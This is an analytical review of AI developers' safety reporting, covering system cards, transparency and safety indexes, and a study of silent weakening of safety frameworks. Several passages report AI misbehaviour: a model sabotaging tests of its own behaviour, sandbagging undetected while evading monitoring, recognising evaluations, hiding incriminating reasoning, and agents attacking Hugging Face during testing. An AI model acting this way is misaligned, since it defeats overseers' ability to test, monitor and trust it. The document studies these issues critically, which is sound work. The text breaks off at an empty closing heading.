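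### Bad results under a reassuring headline

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, compares Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. According to the analysis, Anthropic gave little prominence to some serious declines in safety, reporting them beneath a headline that suggested things were fine.

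UK AISI found the most striking decline, with Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research by working against attempts to test its own behaviour. Mythos 5 was also worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input and at handling conversations about self-harm. The researchers found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and regard this as an industry-wide problem.

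Anthropic published these results in the card, but few people will read its hundreds of pages, so a misleading summary will shape what most people believe. Simula's own summary has a similar weakness, because it gives the sevenfold increase without the underlying rates. A rise from 0.1% to 0.7% would be much less alarming than one from 10% to 70%.

Simula also found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some depended on the company's internal testing software or on very large computing budgets, and others on settings that customers cannot use. Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about test material that had leaked into the model's training data, though it still disclosed more about this than OpenAI or Google did.

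Anthropic had added a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without notifying the user. An outside tester who gets a low score may be unable to tell whether the model lacks the ability or the safeguard lowered the score.

### What if the model recognises the test?

Even a well-documented result can be unreliable if the model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). The model may behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability (sandbagging).

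OpenAI found that when it pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, the model could sandbag without being detected. This weakens the argument that OpenAI would have noticed if Astra had sandbagged on its own initiative, though it does not show that Astra does so.

One way around this problem is to test the model on ordinary work. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. On matched tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI identified misbehaviour by examining the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. In other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there, so it may have received fewer flags partly because it disclosed less. OpenAI treats the simulation as an additional signal about internal use, not as a direct measure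 of safety for outside customers.

GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as this awareness increases, so he reads OpenAI's report of similar alignment scores for the two models as a sign that alignment has worsened. His worry is reasonable, but it assumes that awareness changes the model's behavior, and a model can notice a test without acting differently. He also suspected sandbagging when GPT-6.2's scores fell slightly on some biology tests, though he said this reflected his general concern about sandbagging more than the scores.

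A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, came to a similar view of the industry as a whole. The researcher considers current alignment assessments less reliable than developers claim in their system cards, because models probably recognise the tests and testers may not have drawn out the models' full abilities. According to the same article, METR appears to agree more with the companies, though with more uncertainty than they express.

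### Shorter testing

The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for its safety testing from months to days. McCaslin and colleagues warn that companies produce their reports on "aggressive commercial schedules" and that testers under intense time pressure are more likely to make mistakes.

Tests done on a shorter schedule are not necessarily worse, because a company can automate work that people used to do by hand. But testers need time to find and fix trivial failures, such as those METR encountered with o1. STREAM therefore includes a criterion on how long the developer had to interpret the results before release. A developer could report this in one sentence, which would let readers judge whether the testers had rushed.

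OpenAI has since added some delays of its own. According to the OpenAI card, Astra had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before staff could use it widely as a coding agent.

### Would more detail help attackers?

Developers' best argument for leaving details out of their reports is that some would help people misuse a model. Infobae reports that one of the flaws found in Irregular's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra lets a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. Publishing the full test result before the maintainers fix the flaw would put that system's users at risk. Biology questions can raise the same problem.

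McCaslin and colleagues accept the argument and propose that the developer leave out the sensitive details but show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, which would confirm in the report that it has seen them. Reed and colleagues gave credit for such statements when they scored the three reports. They also suggest that a developer publish one sample question, with parts blacked out if necessary, since that would reveal little of a private test.

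The security argument justifies only some of the omissions. A sample question or a full account of the elicitation could help an attacker, but the number of questions, the number of attempts and the identity of the graders almost certainly could not. The same is true of the score that would have changed the decision, which all three of the 2025 reports left out. Publishing that score would make it harder for a company to release a model that exceeded it. A company may prefer to avoid that constraint, but that is not a security reason for withholding the score.

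Safeguards also make the conclusions harder to check. The Indian Express reports that the widely available version of GPT-6 Astra refuses requests to write working attacks, and according to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI planned to give the advanced cybersecurity features to a group of testers first. The restriction is sensible, but it prevents most researchers from repeating the cybersecurity tests.

Outside evaluators with special access therefore matter more than they did in 2025, and companies have begun to report more of those evaluators' findings. The o3 card included no results from the government institutes, but the 2026 cards for Mythos 5 and GPT-6.2 both include unfavourable results from UK AISI.

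## Do systematic measurements show a decline?

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known measurement, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. However, about two-thirds of that fall comes from changes in which companies the researchers scored, and most of the index concerns matters other than safety. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index lowered several companies' grades in July 2026, but it also measures much more than reporting. The remaining studies measured companies only once, so they cannot show a trend.

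### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish this index, which scores the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. They choose one flagship model per company and ask 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about what the company discloses. The questions cover topics from the size of the training data to the results of risk tests. Each adequate disclosure earns one point.

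| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest score | Who gathered the evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers, from public sources | The original 100 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies, in reports to the researchers | The same 100 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven of the companies; the researchers for the other six | 55 new, 36 adapted, 9 unchanged |

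The scoring is careful. Two researchers score every indicator separately, and in 2025 they agreed 89% of the time before discussing their differences. Each company can then contest its score. But editions are hard to compare because the evidence, the companies and the questions have all changed.

The rise in 2024 was partly an effect of the index itself. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies released new information while taking part, which added 14.2 points to the average. Without it, the average would have been about 44. The disclosures were real, but they depended on companies being willing to fill in a long questionnaire. In 2025, only seven of the 23 companies the researchers contacted agreed to do so.

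In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers wrote. The paper attributes this gap mainly to companies' ability to disclose things an outsider could not find. Companies that decline to take part may also be more secretive in general.

When the researchers had an AI agent repeat their searches for six companies in 2025, it found relevant public information they had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company. The 2023 average was based only on searches by people, so it may be somewhat too low.

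### How an average can fall when no company changes

Suppose an index scores companies A, B and C in its first edition. For the second edition, the researchers replace ten easy questions, which every company could answer, with ten that none answers. Company A drops out, and a secretive company D, which would have scored 20 in the first edition, joins. None of the four companies changes what it discloses.

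| Company | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | Not scored |
| B | 60 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 40 |
| D | Not scored | 10 |
| Average | 60 | 33 |

The average falls by 27 points. Replacing the questions accounts for ten of them, and swapping A for D accounts for the other 17.

Five developers left the index between 2024 and 2025: Adept, Aleph Alpha, Microsoft, Stability AI, and the partnership of BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney joined. Readers can use the published scores to separate the effect of these changes from the rest of the decline.

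| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 14 developers in 2024 | 57.9 |
| The nine that stayed, at their 2024 scores | 55.3 |
| The same nine, at their 2025 scores | 49.2 |
| All 13 companies in 2025 | 40.7 |

The departures lowered the average by 2.6 points and the arrivals by 8.5, so together they account for about 11 of the 17 points. The four newcomers averaged only 21.5. They may have been just as secretive in 2024, when the index did not include them.

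That leaves a fall of 6.1 points among the nine companies that the researchers scored both times. Some of it probably comes from the new questions, several of which the researchers deliberately made stricter. In 2024 a company earned a point for almost any description of what its model could do, while in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. Other questions became easier. A company now has to name only its five largest data sources, and it can earn some points by explaining that a supplier holds the information. The net effect is unclear.

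The researchers were open about the change in criteria. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), announced that later editions would adjust the indicators as the field changed. Their summary, Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025), mentions the new criteria just before it gives the two averages. But many readers will remember only the headline, which doesn't include that caveat.

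### What remains of the decline

Seven of the nine companies scored lower in 2025. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, AI21 Labs 9, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16.

Mistral and Anthropic wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. The other seven companies wrote their own in both years, and their average score fell by only about two points because gains at IBM and Writer partly offset losses at the other five. Of the nine companies, the four frontier developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) lost an average of 13.5 points, with Meta accounting for more than half of their combined loss.

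A score based only on the nine unchanged indicators would be a fairer comparison, though nine questions are few. Wan and colleagues instead give examples of information that companies have stopped disclosing. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named none in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Anyone could download Mistral's 2024 flagship model, but not its 2025 flagship. These examples are the best evidence in the index of a real decline, because they don't depend on how the researchers worded or weighted the questions.

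Two of the examples concern safety more directly. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card described how reviewers and automated systems detected misuse and when OpenAI would warn or ban users. Wan and colleagues found much less about enforcement in the o3 card, although it describes the monitor for biological misuse. Meta listed the kinds of harmful behaviour it considered for Llama 2, such as criminal activity and unqualified medical advice, but published no similar list for Llama 4.

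### How much of the index concerns safety?

Only ten of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition specifically cover a model's risks and the company's measures against them. An eleventh covers whether the company discloses its risk thresholds. A generous count that also includes the indicators on monitoring after release, safeguards in products built on the model, and internal accountability comes to 26. By comparison, 34 indicators cover the data, computing power and other resources that went into the model.

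A company can therefore publish a detailed safety report and still score badly. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the index's scoring sheet for o3, gives OpenAI one point out of 29 on training data and computing, for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it. OpenAI earned seven of ten points on risks and mitigations, as many as Anthropic and more than any other company except IBM.

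| Company | Overall score, 2024 | Overall score, 2025 | Risks, 2025 (of 5) | Mitigations, 2025 (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | 5 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | 3 | 4 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | 1 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | 3 | 4 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 | 0 | 0 |

Transparency about training data and energy use is valuable, but a fall in it is weak evidence about safety testing. The index reports averages for both years on one safety topic, model mitigations, where companies earned 31% of the available points in 2024 and 37% in 2025. This comparison is as unreliable as the overall one because the companies and questions differed between the years, but it does not support the idea that reduced safety disclosure caused the fall in the overall score.

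The index is also better at measuring whether a disclosure exists than how good the evidence is. IBM met the risk evaluation indicator by reporting seven scores, all between 0.81 and 0.87, on a test of harmful output. That is reasonable for a small model for business use, but it would be a very poor basis for judging whether a frontier model could help someone build a biological weapon.

One indicator does bear directly on late reports, because a company meets it only by testing the model's risks before release and publishing the results at release. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI met it in 2025. Wan and colleagues scored Google on Gemini 2.5, so Google's failure to meet it is unsurprising after the delay in spring 2025. OpenAI met it with o3, and the missing card for GPT-4.1 did not count against the company because the index scores only one flagship model per company.

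The researchers selected the flagships in May 2025, so the scores also predate the longer system cards of 2026.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives companies US-style letter grades for their safety practices as a whole. For this fourth edition, published in July, seven experts in AI and its governance graded nine companies on evidence the institute had collected up to 3 June. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six areas and includes model cards, research papers, benchmark results and the companies' survey answers.

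The table compares the July grades with those in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which used evidence up to 8 November 2025. The last two columns show the July grades in the areas closest to safety reporting.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | July score | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B+ |
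| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D | D- | 0.88 | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F | D |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | D- |

Four of the eight companies in both editions received a lower grade, three kept the same grade and only Meta improved. This is a better comparison than the one between the last two transparency indexes, because 35 of the 37 indicators carried over and the two editions are only seven months apart.

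Some of the changes may be very small. OpenAI missed a C+, which starts at 2.3 on the institute's scale, by 0.02 points, so its score may have fallen by anywhere from 0.02 to about 0.4 points. xAI and DeepSeek fell below a D, which starts at 1.0, so xAI lost at least 0.35 points and DeepSeek at least 0.53.

The overall grade is also a poor measure of safety reporting. The two new indicators cover major safety incidents and military use, and a company can do worse on either without publishing any less about its models. The institute reports that OpenAI took the lead in risk assessment in July because of a broader set of tests and more varied outside testing, even though its overall grade fell. xAI's grade fell while it was publishing model cards, which it had not done in early 2025. The institute's complaints about xAI include the lack of any results on AI research ability and of a procedure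 linking test results to release decisions.

The grades depend heavily on judgement. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute averages the results but keeps the individual grades confidential. Outsiders can't tell whether a lower grade reflects worse conduct or stricter marking. However, the institute publishes the evidence behind the grades, so readers can examine it themselves.

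Some indicators also reflect the institute's own advocacy. One is whether a company endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, a call organised by the institute to prohibit developing AI far more capable than people until certain conditions are met. Another is whether the company took part in the institute's survey. These are two of the ten indicators for information sharing, so a company could publish excellent safety reports and still lose credit for opposing the prohibition or ignoring the survey.

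The reviewers are mostly academics, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, but they also include Sneha Revanur, the founder of the advocacy group Encode. Their grades are best read as the opinion of a well-informed panel with a particular view of what responsible companies should do. This does not make the grades wrong. Many safety researchers share some of the institute's concerns, and the institute gives its highest marks to companies that build the systems it wants to restrain.

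The five companies that answered the July survey received the five highest grades. As with the transparency index, they may have scored better because they provided more evidence, or because companies willing to answer are also more careful.

### Studies that measured companies once

Several other studies found large gaps in what companies disclose, but none of them shows whether reporting has increased or decreased.

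Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories of the White House commitments on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the text, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The method's main weakness is that the companies promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments, which accounts for seven of the indicators. On the other 23, a low score may mean that a company kept its promise without publishing proof.

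Protecting models from theft is the clearest example. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on it, but they had good reasons to say little about their security. The 2025 transparency index, which covered a partly different group, found on a similar question that eight of 13 companies had disclosed something, partly because the index had prompted them to. The two studies share two authors, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, and use similar scoring methods, so they are not fully independent checks on each other.

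The White House study ends just before most of the disputed releases. OpenAI earned the top score on evidence from before it released deep research and GPT-4.1. A late report counted as much as a prompt one if it was public by the end of 2024.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face. About 65 discussed safety evaluation, often superficially, while more than 90 covered the model's architecture and performance. Many of the models differ greatly in size and use, and a missing safety section matters far less for a small specialised model than for a frontier one. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found similar gaps in 186 reports by developers. Each type of social impact was missing from between 50% and 92% of the reports.

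The *Atlas* also includes separate scores for 50 models. Three language models judged the documentation for each topic and the majority decided, at a total cost of less than three dollars. xAI scored about 80%, among the highest, in the same month that the transparency index gave it 14 out of 100. The gap shows how much such scores depend on the choice of questions and method.

Several factors could explain this contrast. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of the weight to safety evaluations and critical risks, while the transparency index gives most of its points to other subjects. The index also assessed Grok 3, which had no safety report, whereas the *Atlas* drew on later documentation, including xAI's card for Grok 4.1. Language models may also score too generously or all make the same mistake, so a majority vote among them is weaker evidence than agreement among human experts.

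The AI Agent Index, an academic survey of AI products that carry out long tasks with little supervision, found safety disclosures for only four of 13 highly autonomous agents. The other nine may still be partly documented, because companies often build agents on models that already have a system card. But that card may not cover what happens when a product gives the model access to someone's email or files.

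The largest count covers Chinese developers. In October 2026 The Indian Express reported on a review by SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to 31 of the models (3.6%), and only nine of those had results available by launch.

SemiAnalysis also reported that 813 releases had no safety disclosure. Adding the 31 gives 844, which is 13 short of the total. The two figures measure slightly different things, so they need not add up to the total. The other 13 releases probably had some safety information that did not count as a result for that specific model, such as a result for a whole family of models, but the newspaper does not explain the difference.

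The 3.6% figure probably makes Chinese reporting look worse than a count of only major models would. The nine companies released 857 models, about 95 each, so the total must include many minor versions. Few developers anywhere published such results in 2021. SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent figure for American companies, whose smaller models often lack safety reports too.

Another of its findings is more informative because it covers only the most capable models. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. The other measurements support this finding. Alibaba earned no points for risks or mitigations in the 2025 transparency index, DeepSeek earned two out of ten, and all three Chinese companies in the July 2026 AI Safety Index failed on risk assessment. The absence of such reports is well established,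 but it does not show a decline if the companies never published them.

### Which kinds of decline do the data support?

Meta and OpenAI both disclosed less about how they build their models in 2025 than in 2024, and specific pieces of information disappeared. Mistral's disclosures fell even further, though its change of method makes the size of the drop less certain. The evidence for an industry-wide decline is much weaker than a fall from 58 to 41 suggests.

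The evidence for a decline in safety reporting is weaker. Meta's reporting on Llama 4 was worse than its earlier reporting in some respects, and OpenAI wrote less about enforcing its usage policy. But neither index shows that developers in general published fewer safety results over time, and the reports from Anthropic and OpenAI have grown longer and more detailed since the 2025 scores. The table of publication lags also does not show that delays have steadily grown.

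The AI Safety Index supports the broader claim that a panel of experts thought worse of several companies' safety practices in July 2026 than the institute's previous grades had suggested. A decline in safety practices may matter more than a decline in reporting, but the two are different, because a company can report more about its models while taking greater risks with them. A company can also change the rules against which it reports. *Silent Revision* (2026) examines undisclosed changes to safety frameworks.

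A better measurement of safety reporting would follow the same companies over time, include every major release, and record both the date of the first report and the evidence in it. The STREAM criteria already provide part of this method. Applying them to the 2026 reports from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would show whether those companies' biological and chemical results have become easier to check since Reed and colleagues assessed them in 2025.

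## Have developers weakened the rules that their reports are measured against?

When developers change an existing commitment in a safety framework, they weaken or remove it about three times in four, according to the first study to count such changes. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have each loosened a rule that could have stopped or delayed a release. They have also added new commitments, including some to publish more, and a few of the old rules were hard to defend.

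### How a change of rules changes a report

A safety report compares test results with the thresholds in the developer's safety framework, so revising the framework changes what the next report has to show. OpenAI rated GPT-4o for persuasion in 2024, and in February 2025 it rated deep research "Medium" for cybersecurity, one level above o3-mini. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, removed persuasion from the tracked categories and abolished the ratings "Low" and "Medium". The card for o3 and o4-mini, published the next day, reported only that both models were below High in three categories. The card was complete under the new rules, but readers could no longer see whether a model had moved from Low to Medium.

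OpenAI gave reasons for both changes. It wrote that the lower ratings had played no operational part in its work, and that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and misuse investigations. Persuasive ability is not always harmful. Fortune (2025) pointed to research in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. Still, the lower ratings had been useful to outsiders, even if they made no difference to OpenAI's decisions.

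A developer can also change a threshold and still report the same result. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds for AI research used to cover a model that "can or has been used" to make AI progress accelerate substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. In September 2025 the company removed the figure and the word "can". Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro was below its thresholds under the old wording, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro was below them under the new wording. Someone comparing the two reports would not know that the threshold had changed. Removing "can" matters most, because a test before release can show what a model is able to do but not what people have already done with it.

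### The study of silent revisions

The Google example comes from *Silent Revision*, a September 2026 study by Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute. Zhu collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve developers' safety frameworks. Seven developers had published at least two versions. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments. He counted any statement that binds the company to a practice, whether its wording is as strong as "must" or as weak as "may".

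A change counts as material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, the strength of the obligation, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as its changelog or announcement, would learn of each material change. A change is "announced" if the account makes clear what changed and in which direction, even if only for a group of commitments. It is "partially announced" if the account mentions the commitment or its group but not the direction or substance of the change, and "silent" otherwise.

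The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

- strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI's 2025 revision, for example, contained 42 material changes. OpenAI announced 18 of them, partially announced 14 and did not announce the other 10. The strict rate, which counts partially announced changes as unannounced, is therefore 57% (24 of 42). The lenient rate, which counts only the changes that were not announced at all, is 24% (10 of 42).

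xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so the study gives no rate for them. Across the other eight pairs, 252 of 392 material changes were silent on the strict reading (64%) and 118 on the lenient one (30%). The difference is 134 changes that the companies mentioned too vaguely for a reader to know what had happened.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
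|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
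| Naver, July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, 20 February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No account | No account |
| xAI, August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | No account | No account |
| xAI, December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | No account | No account |
| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account | No account |

Long explanations did not do much to prevent omissions. Anthropic's account of its February 2026 revision ran to more than 14,000 words but, on the strict reading, did not disclose 58 of the 86 changes. Companies that listed more separate items tended to leave out less, though eight pairs are too few to be sure. A marked-up copy showing every edit was the most reliable way to disclose changes. Anthropic has published one for five of its revisions, but not for the February 2026 revision, which was its largest.

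### What the counts show about direction

Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Only eight of these were relocations, which left the commitment only in another document or among non-binding recommendations. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it weakened the commitment in some ways and strengthened it in others. Without those mixed cases, the share is 70%.

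The 75% figure leaves out 173 newly added commitments. If every addition counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up about 48% of all material changes. That would be too generous to developers, since a new commitment may be optional or trivial. But developers have added commitments as well as weakening or removing them. In one revision, Meta added 57 and weakened or removed 11.

The counts also give every commitment the same weight. Microsoft now promises to discuss improving its framework every twelve months instead of every six. That counts as one weakening, and so does Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause training in certain circumstances.

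On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. So the companies omitted weakenings altogether only slightly more often than strengthenings, but they were more likely to mention a weakening without explaining that it was one. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything, and suggests that the people who write changelogs may be keener to describe what they have added.

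The evidence for this gap is also weaker than a p-value of 0.022 suggests. The test assumes that every change is independent, but dozens of them come from the same revision and changelog, and only 54 changes were strengthenings. The gap is in the same direction in seven of the eight pairs, which supports it.

### How reliable is the study?

Zhu, the only author, wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases. Versions of Anthropic's Claude helped with the first round of coding and carried out all the checks. No other person coded the documents independently. The checks therefore show that several language models apply Zhu's rules in similar ways, which is weaker evidence than agreement between people who have no stake in the result.

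The models mostly agreed on whether a change was material and in which direction it went, but agreed less on whether a company had announced it. On that question, two further Claude models scored 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's codes on a standard measure of agreement, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were over whether a change was "announced" or "partially announced".

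The lenient rate is the least stable of the main results. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Counting by section instead of by commitment lowers the strict rate further, to 49%, and the lenient rate to 20%.

Anthropic's two revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes behind the rates, so a model made by Anthropic helped to assess more changes by Anthropic than by any other company. The results do not look favourable to the company, but there is still good reason for a check by human coders or another developer's model. Others can do this because Zhu has published the documents and codes. There is also no comparison with other industries to show whether 64% is unusually high.

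The individual examples are more reliable than the rates because readers can check them against the texts. In its 2023 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for testing. In the 2025 version, OpenAI works with outside testers if it judges that a deployment warrants it and if testing is "available and feasible". None of the twelve items in that version's changelog mentions this change.

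Meta also changed its framework without issuing a new version number. In February 2025 the framework covered models that "match or exceed" the most capable ones. By 28 March Meta had replaced the file with one that left out "match or", so a model that only equalled its rivals was no longer covered. Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April. It is unclear whether the change affected Meta's tests of that model, but a reader who had saved the earlier file would have expected Meta to follow rules that no longer applied.

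### OpenAI's clause on rivals

The most disputed addition to OpenAI's 2025 framework says that if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability in some area without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI disclosed the clause and most of these conditions when it announced the framework.

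Normally OpenAI must show in its report that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm from a High model. If it invoked the clause, it could instead show that its safeguards were better than those of a careless competitor and that releasing the model would add little to the danger. A report could meet that standard even if the total risk was high.

How reasonable the clause is depends on the risk. If anyone can already get reliable help with a biological weapon from a rival's model, refusing the same help protects fewer people, and strict filters still inconvenience legitimate researchers. The argument is much weaker for harm that a model causes by itself. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while working on OpenAI's own tests, and a rival's poor safeguards would not have made that attack less harmful. Yet the clause covers all three of OpenAI's tracked categories without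 distinguishing between misuse and misbehaviour.

Rivals can influence OpenAI's decisions even without the clause. The Safety Advisory Group, which advises OpenAI's leaders on whether safeguards are sufficient, is supposed to consider "the baseline risk from other deployments" in every such assessment. The framework doesn't explicitly require OpenAI to announce how much that factor counted, so a modest effect on an ordinary decision might never become public. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments.

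OpenAI also did not specify the safeguards that would let it continue developing a model at Critical, the framework's top level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

OpenAI seems not to have met that expectation. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the existing framework and set out the model's safeguards in the same announcement. Zhu's collection, compiled that month, contains no version of the framework later than April 2025, apart from a copy with typographical corrections. OpenAI had at least addressed the missing safeguards before releasing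 the model, but readers had to judge them against standards that it published only two days before the rollout began.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the May 2025 version of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause training if a model in training became too capable for the security in place.

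In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. In October 2024 it partly replaced this commitment with a weaker promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's changelog.

Anthropic dropped the general promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

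- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it is safe. Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

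Anthropic's two promises don't cover the case in which several companies are closely matched and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic expects to face that case, and it is also where a promise to stop would hurt the company most. The promises also require clear or strong evidence, so neither applies if Anthropic is unsure about its rivals.

### What Anthropic promised instead

Anthropic replaced the promise with two kinds of published document. Frontier Safety Roadmaps set goals for its security, safeguards and alignment work. These goals are "not hard commitments", and Anthropic grades its own progress on them. One goal was to find weaknesses in its filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists this goal as completed in October 2026, almost three months early, and reports a comparison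 with the outsiders' results on the biological filters. Outsiders could dispute the grade, but Anthropic had published the goal and its deadline beforehand.

Risk Reports matter more for safety reporting. Anthropic promises one every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models. Each must describe the evidence of what the models can do, the protections in place, the remaining risk, and why Anthropic believes the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic must also report noteworthy departures from the practices described in the previous report. If it relies on the argument that rivals would create the danger anyway, it must explain the comparison and get the report approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

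These rules fill some of the gaps in ordinary system cards. A Risk Report must cover any internal model that poses significant risks beyond those of Anthropic's public models, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must publish a discussion of such a model within 30 days of deciding that it qualifies.

Anthropic requires outside review only if a report covers a model of the highly capable kind described above and redactions keep readers from judging the report's conclusions. Anthropic's executives, its board or the Trust decide whether a redaction is that serious. In April 2026, Anthropic strengthened the review provision by giving the Trust the power to request a review and to approve the choice of reviewers.

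Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires the company to tell the public more, but contains fewer promises that could stop it from releasing a model. Anthropic previously had to stop if a report showed that a model had crossed a threshold without the required protections, whereas now it may continue if it explains why. Developers' 2025 reports already left out the results that would have changed their decisions, and Anthropic has now also removed most of the rules that fixed such decisions in advance.

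### Why Anthropic says it changed the policy

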